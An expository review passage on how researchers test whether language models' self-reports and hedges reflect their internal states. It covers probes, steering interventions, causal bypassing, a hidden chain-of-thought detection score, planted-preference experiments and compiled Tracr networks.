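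Researchers who study self-reports use a related baseline, in which a second model tries to describe or predict the first, with mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, whereas Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-explanation when the change was removing a hint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which models inferred their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) notes that a third party could make the same inference by prompting a model with the text.

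Sometimes an even simpler baseline performs as well as the model. In one study, models predicted labels that described whether their activations favoured a learned fact, such as that the capital of France is Paris, or a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital is Rome. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel trained probes on only the initial vectors for the two names. The probes matched or exceeded the models' accuracy without seeing the rest of the prompt, so the task didn't require access to the activations.

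The internal variable needs a similar check. A probe trained to predict correct answers from activations over a whole response may learn to detect hedges, because the activations also represent the words. Its "confidence" would then correlate with hedges by construction. This risk is realistic, since *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten features of the visible answer performed at least as well as hidden-state probes in ordinary text generation.

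### Changing the state and changing the words

To test whether uncertainty leads to hedging, a researcher can add the direction for low confidence to the activations before the model starts a sentence, then count the hedges. Random directions of the same size provide a control, since any large disturbance may change the wording. The researcher should also check that the model's probability for its answer falls. If hedging increases but the answer stays just as probable, the direction may control words like "maybe" rather than confidence.

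To test the opposite direction, whether the text affects the processing, the researcher edits the text. They replace "it is probably 81" with "it is 81", run the model on both versions, and compare its confidence afterwards. They also make an equally long edit unrelated to certainty, such as replacing "so" with "then", to measure how much any change of wording affects confidence. If removing "probably" raises the model's confidence, the word is partly a cause of the state that follows it. A correlation between hedges and later uncertainty would then be weak evidence about the model's state when it produced the hedge.

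*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes another way an intervention can mislead. In causal bypassing, the intervention changes the internal state and also makes the model's report accurate, but the report doesn't depend on the state. For example, a vector that lowers confidence might separately make cautious words more likely. The model's hedges would then match its lower confidence without being caused by it.

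A researcher can look for a bypass by adding the vector at an early layer, then restoring the original confidence at a later layer, before the model chooses its words. If the extra hedges disappear, they probably depended on the change in confidence. If they remain, the vector affected the wording in some other way. This test requires a good measurement of confidence, because an incomplete restoration would leave some of the vector's effect on confidence in place.

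### The Hidden CoT Detection Score

In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) tried to detect step-by-step reasoning without relying on what a model writes about it. They gave 50 school mathematics word problems to two versions of Qwen3 4B, a Thinking version trained to reason at length and an Instruct version trained to follow instructions. They used three prompts for each problem: a request for step-by-step reasoning, a request for only the answer, and a neutral prompt with no instruction about reasoning.

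For each response they measured six features:

- the time taken per token
- the model's average uncertainty about the next token
- the trend in this uncertainty over the response
- how often the model gave the same answer to a reworded question
- how much accuracy fell when an irrelevant sentence about a barking dog preceded the question
- how much accuracy fell when the researchers suppressed the activations for influential steps

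They put the features on a common scale, so that each response became a point in six dimensions, and calculated

score = distance(neutral, answer only) − distance(neutral, step by step)

If the neutral response is 4 units from the answer-only response and 2.5 from the step-by-step one, the score is 1.5. A positive score means the model behaves more like it does when asked to reason.

None of the six is a text feature in the sense that hedges and topic shifts are, because someone with only a page of text can't time the model, see its probabilities, ask it a reworded question or suppress its activations. The score therefore couldn't help an ordinary reader interpret a passage even if it worked perfectly, but it is a good example of what the procedure can reveal.

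The results show that a length control is needed. Singh, Le and colleagues adjusted for length by predicting each feature from the logarithm of the number of tokens and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted values. They also tested questions that should need no multi-step reasoning, such as "What is 8×6?" and how many states the US has.

| Questions | Thinking, before | Thinking, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
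|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 2.37 | 1.87 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| Single-step arithmetic | 1.17 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Factual lookup | 1.90 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

Without the adjustment, the Thinking model scored highly on arithmetic, and almost as highly on looking up facts as on word problems. The original score therefore partly measured how much the model wrote. After the adjustment, only the word problems gave clearly positive scores. The Instruct model's arithmetic score rose but was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

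These controls are weaker than they look because the researchers introduced the adjustment to reduce the control scores. New control tasks chosen after the method was final would be a fairer test. The design also depends on how they stopped the Thinking model from reasoning, which was to insert text saying that it had finished thinking. They did this both when they asked for only the answer and under the neutral prompt. When they didn't insert the text under the neutral prompt, arithmetic scored 2.15 and word problems only 1.02 before the length adjustment.

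Length also differed so much between prompts that no formula could fully correct for it. On a second set of questions, the Thinking model's median response was 6 tokens when the prompt asked for only the answer and 1,012 under the neutral prompt, and the two ranges did not overlap. The adjustment has to assume that its linear fit holds across the gap between them. The researchers also divided the word problems into three groups by the length of the step-by-step response. The scores stayed positive in every group, but the three prompts would still have produced responses of very different lengths within each group.

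A neutral response of 1,000 tokens is also long enough to include visible reasoning. The score may therefore show only that the models write out steps unless told not to, which a reader could see in the text. To find hidden reasoning, the researchers would need neutral responses that contain no written steps but still resemble the step-by-step responses internally.

The intervention was the closest Singh, Le and colleagues came to testing a cause. They set the activations for an influential step to zero at one layer, let the model continue, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from suppressing another step at a similar position. They could calculate this difference in only 41 percent of cases, and it was usually zero. Of the 70 differences that weren't zero, 33 were positive and 37 negative, about the split expected by chance. The test therefore found no evidence that the selected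 steps were more important to the answer than the comparison steps. The researchers call this part preliminary and make no claim about which steps matter.

The results repeated almost exactly with different hardware and software (1.80 and 1.45). This rules out a technical fault, but the models and questions were the same. On the second set, which had yes-or-no questions, the adjusted score was 0.72 for the Thinking model and a non-significant 0.29 for the Instruct model. A small test on a Gemma model gave 1.54 on word problems, but this score couldn't be adjusted because the response lengths weren't recorded.

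The researchers report averages and p-values, which don't show how well the score identifies reasoning in a single case. The published figures allow a rough estimate if the scores follow a bell curve. After the adjustment, the AUROC for telling word problems from arithmetic questions would be about 0.7 for the Thinking model and 0.6 for the Instruct model. These estimates are doubtful because the researchers scaled the features separately for each kind of question.

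### Models with planted preferences

Nobody has ground truth for what a model was doing when it wrote a sentence. Some researchers therefore build the process themselves, so that they know what a correct report would say.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 fictional buyers. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the buyer chose the option with the highest weighted total:

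value of an option = Σ weightᵢ × attributeᵢ

In a simplified hypothetical case, Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and distance from the city a weight of −40, with each attribute scaled from 0 to 1. A condo with the highest ceilings (1) at the greatest distance (1) scores 80 − 40 = 40. A central condo (distance 0) with ceilings at 0.4 scores 0.4 × 80 = 32, so Macbeth picks the distant one.

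The models saw 50 choices for each buyer but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights that the models had learned. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

| Correlation of reported and learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
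|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting other buyers' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so a model couldn't infer them from what people usually want, as the original models' results confirm. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier answers, which were in other conversations. Their reports must therefore have depended on something that training had changed inside them.

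But the same examples that taught a model to choose high ceilings for Macbeth might also have taught it to say that Macbeth values high ceilings, without the statement depending on the process that makes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models introspect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a related experiment in which a model acquired a preference for risk through a steering vector alone and could still describe that preference. This makes it less likely that the model memorised the description separately, but the vector could still affect both the choice and the description.

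Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models so they could examine this. Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. The 4 and 8 billion parameter models ended with negative correlations, meaning their reports tended to be the reverse of how they chose.

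The accuracy of the reports depended just as much on the stage of training. In a tuned version of the largest model, after 1,000 training steps, the choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted weights, but the reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights the model was using. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 for the choices and 0.83 for the reports. A researcher who tested the reports at only one stage would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

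To find out whether choices and reports shared a cause, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small add-on networks, each pair on one new buyer. In each pair, one network extended the early version of the model and reported its weights inaccurately, while the other extended the late version and reported them accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. The cosine similarity between the two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 in the networks that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others.

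They checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring the effect on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full effect. This suggests that what drives the choice also drives the report, which is the kind of evidence needed to address causal bypassing.

The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, and their spread implies an AUROC of roughly 0.8 if they follow a bell curve, so Atkinson and colleagues say the method can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones. All the models that reported accurately in this comparison also came from the late version, so the stage of training may explain part of the difference. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate than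 when they trained all 40, which supports their explanation that a preference has to be stored in an early enough layer for the model to put it into words.

### Networks built from known programs

Researchers can also specify a model's whole computation themselves, so that every step is known. A tool called Tracr does this by translating a short program, written in the language RASP, directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

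*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) used such networks to study processes that give identical outputs. One example is addition on a clock with p hours, where 3 + 4 is 2 if p is 5. One program stores a separate answer for each of the p² sums, and another applies one shared rule to them all. Each answer depends on p scores, but raising them all equally changes nothing, so there are p − 1 independent ways to alter it. The stored table can therefore change in p²(p − 1) independent ways and the shared rule in only p − 1, which is 100 and 4 when p is 5. The two programs give identical answers until someone changes their internals, when a change to the table can affect one sum while a change to the rule affects many.

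Lžičař also compiled two programs that detect the letter a followed by b, one directly and the other in smaller steps. They gave the same output at all 98 positions across all sequences of up to four letters. Lžičař removed an intermediate step and tried to predict the effect from small changes along two directions in the activations. Predictions from the directions that the compiler had assigned to that step were almost perfect, while predictions from other steps' directions had errors of at least 0.67, where 0 is perfect.

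Two results limit what such a test can establish. The best of 500 random pairs of directions had errors of only 0.009 to 0.058, so a researcher who searched widely without the program could find a wrong explanation that worked nearly as well. At the final step before the output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one, so an intervention close to the output may reveal little about the process that produced it.

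Compiled networks also have unusual weights. To get more realistic weights, researchers train a network normally while forcing its internal steps to match those of a known program. *InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 very small networks trained this way, each with only one algorithm. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 programs, but 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and another program took too long to compile, which left eight. The remaining programs may be those that are easiest for a network to learn.

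*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from compiled networks may not generalise to naturally trained ones. Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of network aren't completely different. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained small transformers on simple algorithmic tasks without planting any program. They could often extract a short RASP program from the transformers that also worked on inputs longer than those used in training. A large language model performs far more tasks, and nobody knows whether its processing of an ordinary question could be reduced to such a short program.

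### How far success transfers

Testing a method on a known program that researchers planted in a model is most useful for finding methods that fail. If a method can't recover the planted program, there is little reason to trust it on an ordinary model. Success is weaker evidence, because the planted program is usually simpler than the processes a model learns in ordinary training, and more separate from everything else the model does.

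Compiled networks can show that a method measures an internal step correctly, but not that any wording reflects that step, because they output only labels or numbers and never phrases like "perhaps" or "I notice". The planted preferences come closer to testing the link between text and process, because the model has to state something about its own decision. But it does so by filling in five numbers on a form, and a correct −40 for distance doesn't show that the model would mention distance if a user asked why it had chosen a condo.

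Plunkett and colleagues tested some transfer to ordinary preferences. They asked the models to choose for 100 new buyers whose preferences nobody had planted, so the models used whatever weights they already had. Practice at reporting planted weights raised the accuracy of their reports on these existing weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. However, these weights were not random, so a model that knows most people like low prices could guess that it favours them too. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such common sense explains why most of their models were better than chance before any training. Another model's guesses about the same choices would show how accurate an outsider could be.

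A closer test would train a process into a model without training the wording that might reveal it. A researcher could make a model unsure about a random half of a set of invented facts, for example by training it on conflicting answers for that half, and remove every hedge from the training text. If the model later hedged more about those facts when it wrote in its own words, it couldn't be imitating hedges it had seen about them. Because the facts were chosen at random, their subject and apparent difficulty wouldn't explain the result either. A second model that had never seen the facts could then read the same answers, to show how much uncertainty the hedges themselves cause.
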